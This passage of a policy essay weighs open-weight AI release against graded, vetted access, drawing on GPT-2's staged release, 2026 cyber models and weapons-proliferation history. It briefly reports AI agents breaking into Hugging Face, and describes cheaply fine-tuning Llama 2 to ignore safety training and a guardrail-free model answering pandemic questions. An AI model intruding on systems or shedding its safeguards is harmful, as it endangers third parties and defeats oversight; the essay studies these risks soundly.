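In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) look for such controls in the history of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. They say that access to open-weight AI increases the risk that terrorists and small pariah states will make biological weapons or attack power grids and other vital systems. They want governments and companies to keep the weights of the most advanced models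 from these "rogue actors", track the specialised chips that run them, and make AI services detect and refuse malicious requests, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known germs.

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips to uranium, which is a good comparison because chips are physical, scarce and hard to make. Weights are different, since anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. This is a reason to protect dangerous weights strictly before release, because there is very little hope of controlling them afterwards, but it does not show which weights are dangerous. The paper also warns that a state with a monopoly on the most powerful AI could use it to build an "unshakable totalitarian regime", which is Bostrom's difficulty in another form.

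### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a narrower position in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. He was replying in part to that month's open letter defending open weights, which Anthropic had declined to sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry's campaign to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American systems. There were also reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

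Amodei says Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thinks open-weights models may carry more risk than closed ones, because developers can hardly monitor or restrict their use and cannot withdraw them after release. He says banning American businesses from using them would not reduce that risk, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones who want to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks.

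His greater worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. For this danger he considers it irrelevant whether anyone releases the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. He asks for three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
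- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Alignment risks are those that come from a model not behaving as its makers intend.

He notes approvingly that recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models from such testing, including those from start-ups and universities.

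He opposes a blanket ban on open weights, though people can easily mistake his position for one. He wants regulators to look at what a model can do, and says testing should show whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, increase competition in some uses and give customers more control. He does not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears it would help attackers more, since an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence would take years.

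The statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. If failure blocks release, the test could allow a company to offer a model through its own servers, where it can block users, but not to publish the model's weights. This would not ban all open models, since less dangerous ones could still be released, but it could keep the most capable ones closed.

Critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Amodei denies that he wants protection from competition. Anthropic sells access to closed models, but so do OpenAI and Google, which signed the letter within days. Commercial interest therefore does not fully explain who took which side. Amodei's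 proposal would also apply to Anthropic's own models. The cost of a mandatory test would still fall more heavily on a small developer than on Anthropic, unless the threshold for testing is high enough to exempt the small developer.

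## The case for graded access

Under Amodei's proposal, a company whose model failed a safety test might have to keep the weights private but could perhaps still sell access to the model. Supporters of graded access, which gives different people different degrees of access, think similar arrangements would resolve many hard cases. Hospitals already handle morphine this way. Anyone may read about what it does, a patient can take the dose a doctor prescribed, and only a few staff have the key to the cupboard.

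On this view, a developer has several separate choices between publishing a model and hiding it. It can admit only security engineers whose identity it has checked, and let them search only their own employer's software for flaws. It can admit everyone after six months, or publish the model's documentation and withhold its weights. The archive system Mukurtu already grades access to recordings in this way.

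### What each step allows

Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, named this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. The developer lets people use a model without giving them the model itself. It has to restrict what they can do with the model and prevent them from escaping those restrictions by altering or copying it. A developer that publishes the weights can't prevent this, however strict its licence.

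Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis at Oxford, explains why AI researchers originally had no such arrangement. At the main AI conferences, authors get credit for a paper but no right to stop anyone from using its ideas. Colleagues also expect them to post their code online, and often the trained model, so that others can check the results. This is much like a biologist sharing a lab notebook, except that others can run the code and the model. Shevlane writes that AI systems have been shared with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because scientists treated them as scientific knowledge when they were also potentially hazardous machines. Under structured access, a scientist can check many of a model's results through an API without owning a copy. Scientists who want to study how the model works internally usually still need the weights.

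Irene Solaiman, who worked on release policy at OpenAI and later at Hugging Face, described the release options as a gradient in 2023. It runs from closed models through hosted and API access to downloadable and fully open ones, much like the seven levels in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. She also included staged release, which fits a little awkwardly because it concerns when people get a model, while the other levels concern how they use it.

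Developers can also vary access within a level. Solaiman and colleagues point out that some APIs show the scores from which a model picks its next word, which give a researcher more information than the finished text does. If a developer publishes code that depends on its own private software libraries, outsiders can read the code but hardly run it.

### GPT-2 in four steps

The first large trial of graded access in AI began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a user's text for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full one because the company worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told the US Congress in June that the release was a prototype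 for responsible norms, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Some researchers thought withholding the model was wise, while others called it a publicity stunt.

OpenAI released four versions, each with more parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights:

- In February it published a version with about 124 million parameters.
- In May it published one with 355 million, and shared larger versions with selected research partners.
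- In August it published one with 774 million, along with a report on the first six months.
- In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion.

The intervals between releases gave researchers time to run tests. A group at Cornell University asked readers to rate the credibility of the generated text out of 10. The May version scored 6.1, the August version 6.7 and the full model 6.9, so OpenAI learned before releasing the full model that its text would be only slightly more convincing than the August version's. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

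OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model may have prevented misuse, or the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The second explanation seems more likely, because anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, and the large volume of GPT-2 fake news that OpenAI feared never appeared. Some misuse would have gone unnoticed, though, since nobody can count the fake reviews that readers took for real ones.

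Outsiders built similar models before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2. In May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model of about the same size, trained to write fake news so that it could also detect it. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he didn't want to undermine a norm that might matter more for later models. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a version that used about $50,000 worth of computing, and said others could do the same. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had not been particularly useful for work that was "very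 easily replicable", but that it might set a precedent.

Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 about GPT-2, its successor GPT-3 and new ethics rules at AI conferences. He argues that staged release depends on coordination. A developer that delays release gains time only until another capable team releases a similar model. OpenAI persuaded Leahy, but it would have had to persuade everyone else who could copy the model, and Google's free computing credits were helping outsiders copy it. Shevlane found minor successes and slow progress, and resistance from both researchers and the institutions that reward them for publishing. Interviews can help explain why people resisted, but they can't show whether the delay prevented any harm, and Shevlane did not try to establish how serious the risks were.

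### From stages to customers

Each stage of GPT-2's release was irreversible and applied to everyone. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights and let approved developers use the model through an API, so it could make decisions about individual customers and change them later. Shevlane credits this arrangement with letting the company treat risky uses separately from safe ones and revise its rules as it learns. GPT-3 also took far more computing power to reproduce than GPT-2, so fewer outsiders could make the restrictions pointless.

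For the next few years, most companies tested their models, added safeguards and then offered much the same version to every customer. In 2026 several of them began sorting customers again, because their models had become very good at finding flaws in software. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish an engineer from an intruder, so it must refuse both or help both. Vetting gives the company some information about who is asking.

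Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April with a group of selected organisations. A week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the model can also look for weaknesses in software without seeing the source code. Individuals who join the wider access scheme prove their identity with a photo of a government ID (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* put the first group of users at a few hundred.

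By August OpenAI had moved this work into a programme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for authorised attacks on a client's systems, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November OpenAI gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gives it the highest risk rating in its own safety framework. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports the company's claim that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, and notes that outsiders have verified little of this. The ordinary version of Astra refuses some security requests.

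Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave it only to members of its Fairwind Program. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these members would also get a version without the guardrails against cyber misuse. More than 650 organisations had joined Fairwind before Argon arrived, according to ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* says members may not resell or share their access.

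| Model | Who gets in first | What they must show | What others don't get | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April 2026) | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | Identity, then further evidence of working in cyber defence | The version that refuses less | Thousands of verified people and hundreds of teams in the wider scheme; no date for the public |
| GPT-6 Cyber, based on GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Approval for authorised security work; by default, requests must come from approved networks | The version trained to find and exploit flaws | All approved Red customers in the following weeks |
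| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Governments, operators of critical infrastructure, technology companies and other Fairwind partners | Vetting of the organisation, a phishing-resistant login, and use only by internal security teams | At first the whole model, and also the version without cyber guardrails | "As soon as possible"; paying users got the guarded version on 13 October |

These entry tests show more about who customers are than about what they intend to do. A verified engineer may still be dishonest or careless, so the companies also have to watch how people use the models. OpenAI has added checks on whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches what the user has permission to do. But monitoring is a problem for some honest customers. A firm that tests a bank's software may have promised not to show the code to anyone, and OpenAI warns that it may limit uses it cannot see.

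Google held Argon back from the public for only 13 days. Americans could then use it with a $20-a-month subscription, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Thirteen days may be long enough to adjust safeguards with early users' help, but it is very short for repairing software. Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in a program that hospitals use worldwide, but did not say whether anyone had fixed it. Most of the lasting protection will have to come from Argon's guardrails.

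Vetted defenders seem to be using these models well. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a November report by two European Union security bodies that used several leading models, including OpenAI's, to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. Poland's national cyber response team also used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software, and the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed. OpenAI chose these examples, and they don't show whether the same teams would have done worse with an open model.

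### Grading open weights

A developer can't cancel anyone's access to weights it has published, so it has to decide how much access to give before release. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. They want tiers, with more openness for models that have been shown to be safe. One rule for all open-weight models would be crude, since the largest of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face was about 400 times the size of the smallest. The tiers would also need a common standard, because at present one company can publish a barely tested model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

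The developer could also move towards open release gradually. SmarterX describes a plan from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab to start with a monitored API and widen access only when the evidence supports it, ending with published weights. *Position* (2025) suggests a different compromise, requiring the leading laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their best models. Outsiders could then study a similar model without getting the original's full capabilities, although the small model may lack the behaviour that makes the large one dangerous.

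Tech Policy Press discusses the common objection that testing open models is pointless because people can remove their safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. The answer may not describe a method that works, but the example shows why testing the model with its safeguards in place would be misleading. Evaluators could instead remove the safeguards before testing, since a determined attacker would use that version. It is reasonable that this would make the test harder to pass for an open model than for a closed one.

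The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute, a New York think tank, hopes this would draw developers away from Chinese models, which accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones.

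The timing would be difficult. The institute admits that the period in which a model is both competitive and safe to publish is narrow. It cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that the best open Chinese models trail the leading closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. If an American laboratory publishes a model more than 7 months after first selling it, attackers already have something equally capable, so the release adds little risk, but customers have little reason to switch to it. If it publishes after less than 4 months, the release gives everybody a new capability. That leaves a window of about three months, which moves closer to the launch date as Chinese developers catch up. A laboratory also can't honestly promise a release date if the release depends on a test that the model might fail.

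### Who gets through the check

Critics say vetting favours large organisations. The early users of GPT-6 Cyber include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and OpenAI names US Bank and the security company Zscaler among those in its earlier programme. Companies like these have security departments and lawyers who can fill in the forms. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of free software may have neither. Fairwind's restriction to internal security teams would probably also exclude freelancers.

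OpenAI says it wants clear criteria and automated checks, and that it does not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but it still writes the criteria. Its better answer is that individuals as well as companies can apply to its basic scheme, and that it will spend money on defenders with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This makes access cheaper for a rural hospital that passes the check, but does not help a volunteer who fails it.

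Even a good check will exclude many honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them are criminals. If the check stops nine of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of everyone else, it lets in one criminal and turns away about 500 honest applicants. These figures are invented, but honest applicants will almost always far outnumber criminals, so even a small error rate affects many of them. The company also has more reason to worry about the criminal, who could end up in the news, than about any of the 500.

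Some defenders will need help before they can apply for access. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but safeguards blocked their requests. According to the Manhattan Institute, they completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. A vetting programme could have prevented the refusals by approving Hugging Face in advance, but it would have to do the same for every organisation that might be attacked. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports complaints from some security researchers that the limits on Daybreak's Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open models with the guardrails removed.

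### Leaks and rivals

Graded access to weights can end with a single leak. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan, and after that Meta's decisions about who should have access hardly mattered.

With a hosted model, a thief who steals a customer's password can use the model only until the company notices. Such thefts are almost certain in a large programme. If each of 650 organisations had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of an account each year, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be more than 99 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶⁵⁰). Google's demand for phishing-resistant logins and OpenAI's use of approved networks are therefore sensible.

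Distillation, training one model on another's answers, is a slower kind of leak. The Manhattan Institute says Chinese laboratories have used fraudulent accounts to do this. It also reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, claimed the Chinese company Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model called Fable. Vetting should make distillation harder, because customers have to prove who they are before they can collect answers, but it doesn't protect the versions that companies sell to everyone.

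Graded access also loses its point if a rival gives the same capability away. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that this happened within weeks of Anthropic's restrictions on its Mythos model. Two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software by combining older open-weight models. But Anthropic had already announced that the software contained serious flaws, and flaws are easier to find when you know they exist, as Bostrom's account of idea hazards would predict.

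Supporters of graded access can concede that rivals will catch up, because they are mostly trying to gain time. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers its partners a "critical head start", a more modest aim than keeping a capability secret. If open models follow 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, a restricted programme gives defenders about that long to fix the flaws the new model finds. Anyone the programme admits three months late has lost around half of that time.

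## Is information what a would-be attacker lacks?

A head start for defenders is useful only if attackers could use the capability once they had it. But some people think a lack of skill, materials and money stops nearly everyone who might want the deadliest weapons, so publishing one more result or model adds little risk. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (weapons of mass destruction), Dennis lists some of what a country needs to become a nuclear power. A published paper supplies none of the items on the list, which include enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project.

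How much a publication helps attackers depends on how many of them lack the information and how many could act on it. Let *i* be the chance that an attacker has the necessary information, *s* the chance that someone with the information has the skill to use it, and *m* the chance that someone with both can get the materials without getting caught. An attempt then succeeds with probability *i* × *s* × *m*, and a publication that raises *i* by Δ*i* raises that probability by Δ*i* × *s* × *m*. Suppose half of all attackers lack the information and a paper gives it to them, *s* is 2 per cent, and *m* is 10 per cent. The paper then adds 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one success in every 1,000 attempts.

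These figures are invented, but one extra success in 1,000 attempts is a lot if a success could kill millions of people. The skill barrier may also fall later, when nobody can take the paper back. If a new tool raised *s* to 20 per cent, the same paper would add ten successes in every 1,000 attempts. The argument therefore supports publication only while skill and materials remain hard to get.

### Three physicists and a library

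In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore began testing how far public information could take a country towards a nuclear bomb. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American officials were worried about the fifth, sixth and "Nth". For the Nth Country Experiment, the laboratory chose physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left the experiment.

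According to the National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified documents, the physicists could use only open literature and unclassified computer support. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them whether they were on the right track. They still needed security clearances, because American law made any weapon design secret from the moment somebody thought of it.

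They had to produce a "credible" bomb design with a militarily significant yield. They chose the harder of the two known types, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work.

Whether the bomb would have worked is still disputed. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, had told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. But according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), two critics whose review appears in the report found that the laboratory's more detailed calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures, and called confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". The historian Alex Wellerstein observed in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that nothing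 in the report implies that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. Censors have blacked out so much of the report that outsiders can't settle the question.

The experiment did not test the rest of the job. Nobody made a single part, and the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had the factories it needed. The report estimated that plutonium plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. When somebody at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done what these three did, Frank suggested not, because they ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

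They also had twenty more years of published physics than the scientists who built the first bomb, and they knew that a bomb was possible. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear Proliferation*, quotes General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project. Groves testified in 1945 that the biggest secret was that the bomb had gone off, and that this told the world's scientists more than anything else could. In Bostrom's terms, the fact that a bomb could work was an idea hazard, and the United States had revealed it by using the weapon.

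If the design was sound, secrecy did little to stop capable physicists from designing a bomb, and the main obstacle to building one was the shortage of plutonium. But the US government treats even public information as potentially harmful. It still withholds the list of publications the physicists read, although anyone could find them in a library. The list would save another team a lot of searching.

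### What the blueprints left out

Frank told officials at the briefings that many people after the war had imagined the bomb had a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. He thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer than blueprints. Two University of Edinburgh sociologists, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), later made this a general argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, which exists in people and disappears with them. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them back would have to reinvent much of the work, a little like a Mountain Ok specialist reconstructing a rite that his predecessor had died without passing on. Ritchie (2023),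 in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also counts the loss of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament last.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give the main historical evidence in a newspaper article on the same research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the design work to be easy once they had the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

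The Soviet bomb project is a test of how much a blueprint helps. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, Stalin gave the project top priority, and they set out to copy the American design. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the American bomb, but took longer than the original project and ended up with a noticeably different design.

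These cases are good evidence that information was not enough, but weaker evidence that missing skill caused the delay, because both countries also had to produce nuclear material. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that making plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. The British case is harder for them to explain, since several British scientists had worked on the original bomb and must have brought some practical experience home. Perhaps a few people could not bring back the skills of several thousand, or perhaps British industry was the main limit.

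MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who insisted that their enormous computer programs did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers in 1995, and the number was falling. But the two sociologists say their findings do not rule out a crude device, built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. Their argument applies best to weapons that have to be reliable and efficient. It is less reassuring about someone who would settle for a bad bomb, although that person would still need the nuclear material.

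### Aum Shinrikyo's failures

Small groups don't have a state's industry or time. The best-documented example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that began as a yoga studio in the 1980s and came to believe it should hasten the end of the world. Aum recruited some of Japan's brightest people and received hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counterterrorism centre at the US military academy at West Point.

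Much of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme comes from interviews with imprisoned members, some of them on death row, reported in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, calls the programme the most extensive biological weapons effort any non-state group is known to have had. The programme's head had trained in veterinary medicine and gone on to doctoral study in virology, and another senior member was a physician. From 1990 to 1993 the group produced many tonnes of material that it believed to be deadly and released it near targets including an airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. As far as anyone knows, this harmed no one. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the material, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of illness.

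Aum probably never obtained a dangerous form of either agent it worked on. Bleek thinks that even if it had, it would have failed at some later stage. The programme's head knew about viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria, which he was trying to grow. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded from the failures that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

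Aum had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured many more. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference at the launch of the interview study's first edition. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas somebody with the right training can follow a recipe for a chemical agent (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, published instructions help a chemist more than a biologist, and one rule for all "dangerous information" would work poorly.

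But Aum failed partly through incompetence. It sent members to Serbia to research earthquake machines and had little patience for technical difficulties. Bleek warns that future groups may be less inept. The other known attempt to make and spread this kind of weapon, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who would have had the experience Aum lacked.

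Two cases can't establish a general rule, but other histories suggest something similar. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to developing biological weapons. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a favourable summary, calls the book a corrective to the belief that such weapons are easy and cheap to make "given current technology". Would-be attackers may also lack interest. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History cites John Mueller of the Cato Institute, who says al-Qaeda allegedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction.

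### A coach that answers back

All these groups learned from papers, blueprints and one another. An AI model can answer questions about a problem that has just come up, analyze a photograph of it, and suggest what to try next. A human supervisor does much the same for an apprentice, and a knowledgeable adviser would probably have noticed some of Aum's mistakes. If a model can give this kind of help, it raises *s* as well as *i*.

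*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an early exercise concerned only with information. Seventeen people in the Boston area pretended to be bioterrorists and tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The organisers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its relatives, so it would be unlikely to cause another pandemic. The participants questioned two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. The ordinary version usually refused to help, but the other, which a developer had fine-tuned for about $200 to ignore its safety training, nearly always tried to.

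Gopal and colleagues found that nobody got all the information needed in one to three hours, although one person came very close. They conclude that releasing the weights of future, more capable models will spread the ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction, however good the original safeguards are.

The exercise shows that people can remove safeguards cheaply once they have the weights. It can't show uplift, because participants could also search the web and no comparison group used the web alone. Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argue that models save people the trouble of finding and understanding it, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. That is plausible, but testing it would also require a comparison group. Several participants learned that the project would be feasible for someone with suitable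 laboratory skills, but the exercise doesn't show how many people have those skills or could acquire them with a model's help.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that tested the skills directly. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A random 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours every weekday on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked towards was harmless. Before the researchers divided them into groups, everyone took safety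 training and a four-hour course in using AI models. Nobody taught them laboratory skills, and they had to work out for themselves which supplies they needed, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). On cell growing alone, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner.

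So few people finished that the main comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a further analysis that they had not planned. In that analysis, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them, but a much larger effect looks unlikely for these novices and these models.

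Small gains on individual tasks could still matter, because an attacker has to complete them all. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or nearly 2.9. The trial did not show so large a gain, and the same analysis estimates a factor of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

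Records of what people did help explain the modest effect. The models gave step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and supplies wrong. The researchers suggest that novices may also lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, though the trial did not test this. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them. The people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

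One result goes against the argument from tacit knowledge. Growing cells is a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor, and the researchers expected it to be hard, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it in eight weeks. Some tacit knowledge seems learnable from videos and repeated failure, provided somebody supplies a working laboratory and unlimited attempts.

Hong and colleagues did supply those things, and no participant had to buy materials, set up equipment or avoid the police, so in these respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. It was also harder in some ways, because participants could not study at home or ask a friend. No participant closely resembled the head of Aum's programme, who had years of scientific training but lacked one particular kind of experience. Someone with that training can tell a good answer from a bad one and might gain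 more from a model than a beginner does. A trial with trained scientists working outside their own speciality would be more informative about groups like Aum.

The models are also out of date. Most of the trial ran on systems released by June 2025, with GPT-5 arriving in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The researchers note that newer biology software makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the tasks the models did badly, and that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. The figure of 1.4 is therefore a starting point for judging a model from late 2026, and developers who cite it as evidence that a new model is safe are relying on a measurement of older models.

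### Telling and doing

Attackers' lack of hands-on skill provides much less protection in software than in biology. In biology, a person still has to carry out the model's instructions, but a model that writes an attack program has already done the skilled part. It can also test the program and fix errors in seconds, whereas a novice in a lab may wait days to find out that her cells have died. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working attacks on hundreds of flaws in Linux. If that claim holds up, those attacks are finished tools that somebody else could run.

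In the earlier formula, *s* then depends mainly on the model's skill, and *m* is little more than a computer and an internet connection. An attacker still has to reach the target, stay unnoticed and profit from the break-in, though a model may help with some of that too. Publishing such a model's weights releases the skill along with the information. Aum's failures therefore offer little reassurance about publishing a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

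In biology, too, AI models could begin to carry out work as well as explain it. Hong and colleagues say their estimate does not cover models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. A person who could send instructions to an automated laboratory would need much less skill, though she would still have to get her DNA orders past the companies that screen them.

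## Can danger be recognised before publication?

A company that screens DNA orders has to recognise a dangerous sequence before shipping it. Journal editors, research funders and AI developers have a similar job, but often have no list to check a new result against. Withholding works only if somebody spots the dangerous result in time, and its drawbacks become serious if they also stop many harmless ones. Biologists have argued in public over what to withhold since 2001, and their record is probably the best evidence of how well people make these decisions.

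### A mouse virus and a dead virus

In the late 1990s Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra were trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, which periodically overrun Australian farms. They altered the mousepox virus, which does not infect people, but it unexpectedly killed the mice, including some that the team had vaccinated. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that somebody might be able to make smallpox overcome its vaccine.

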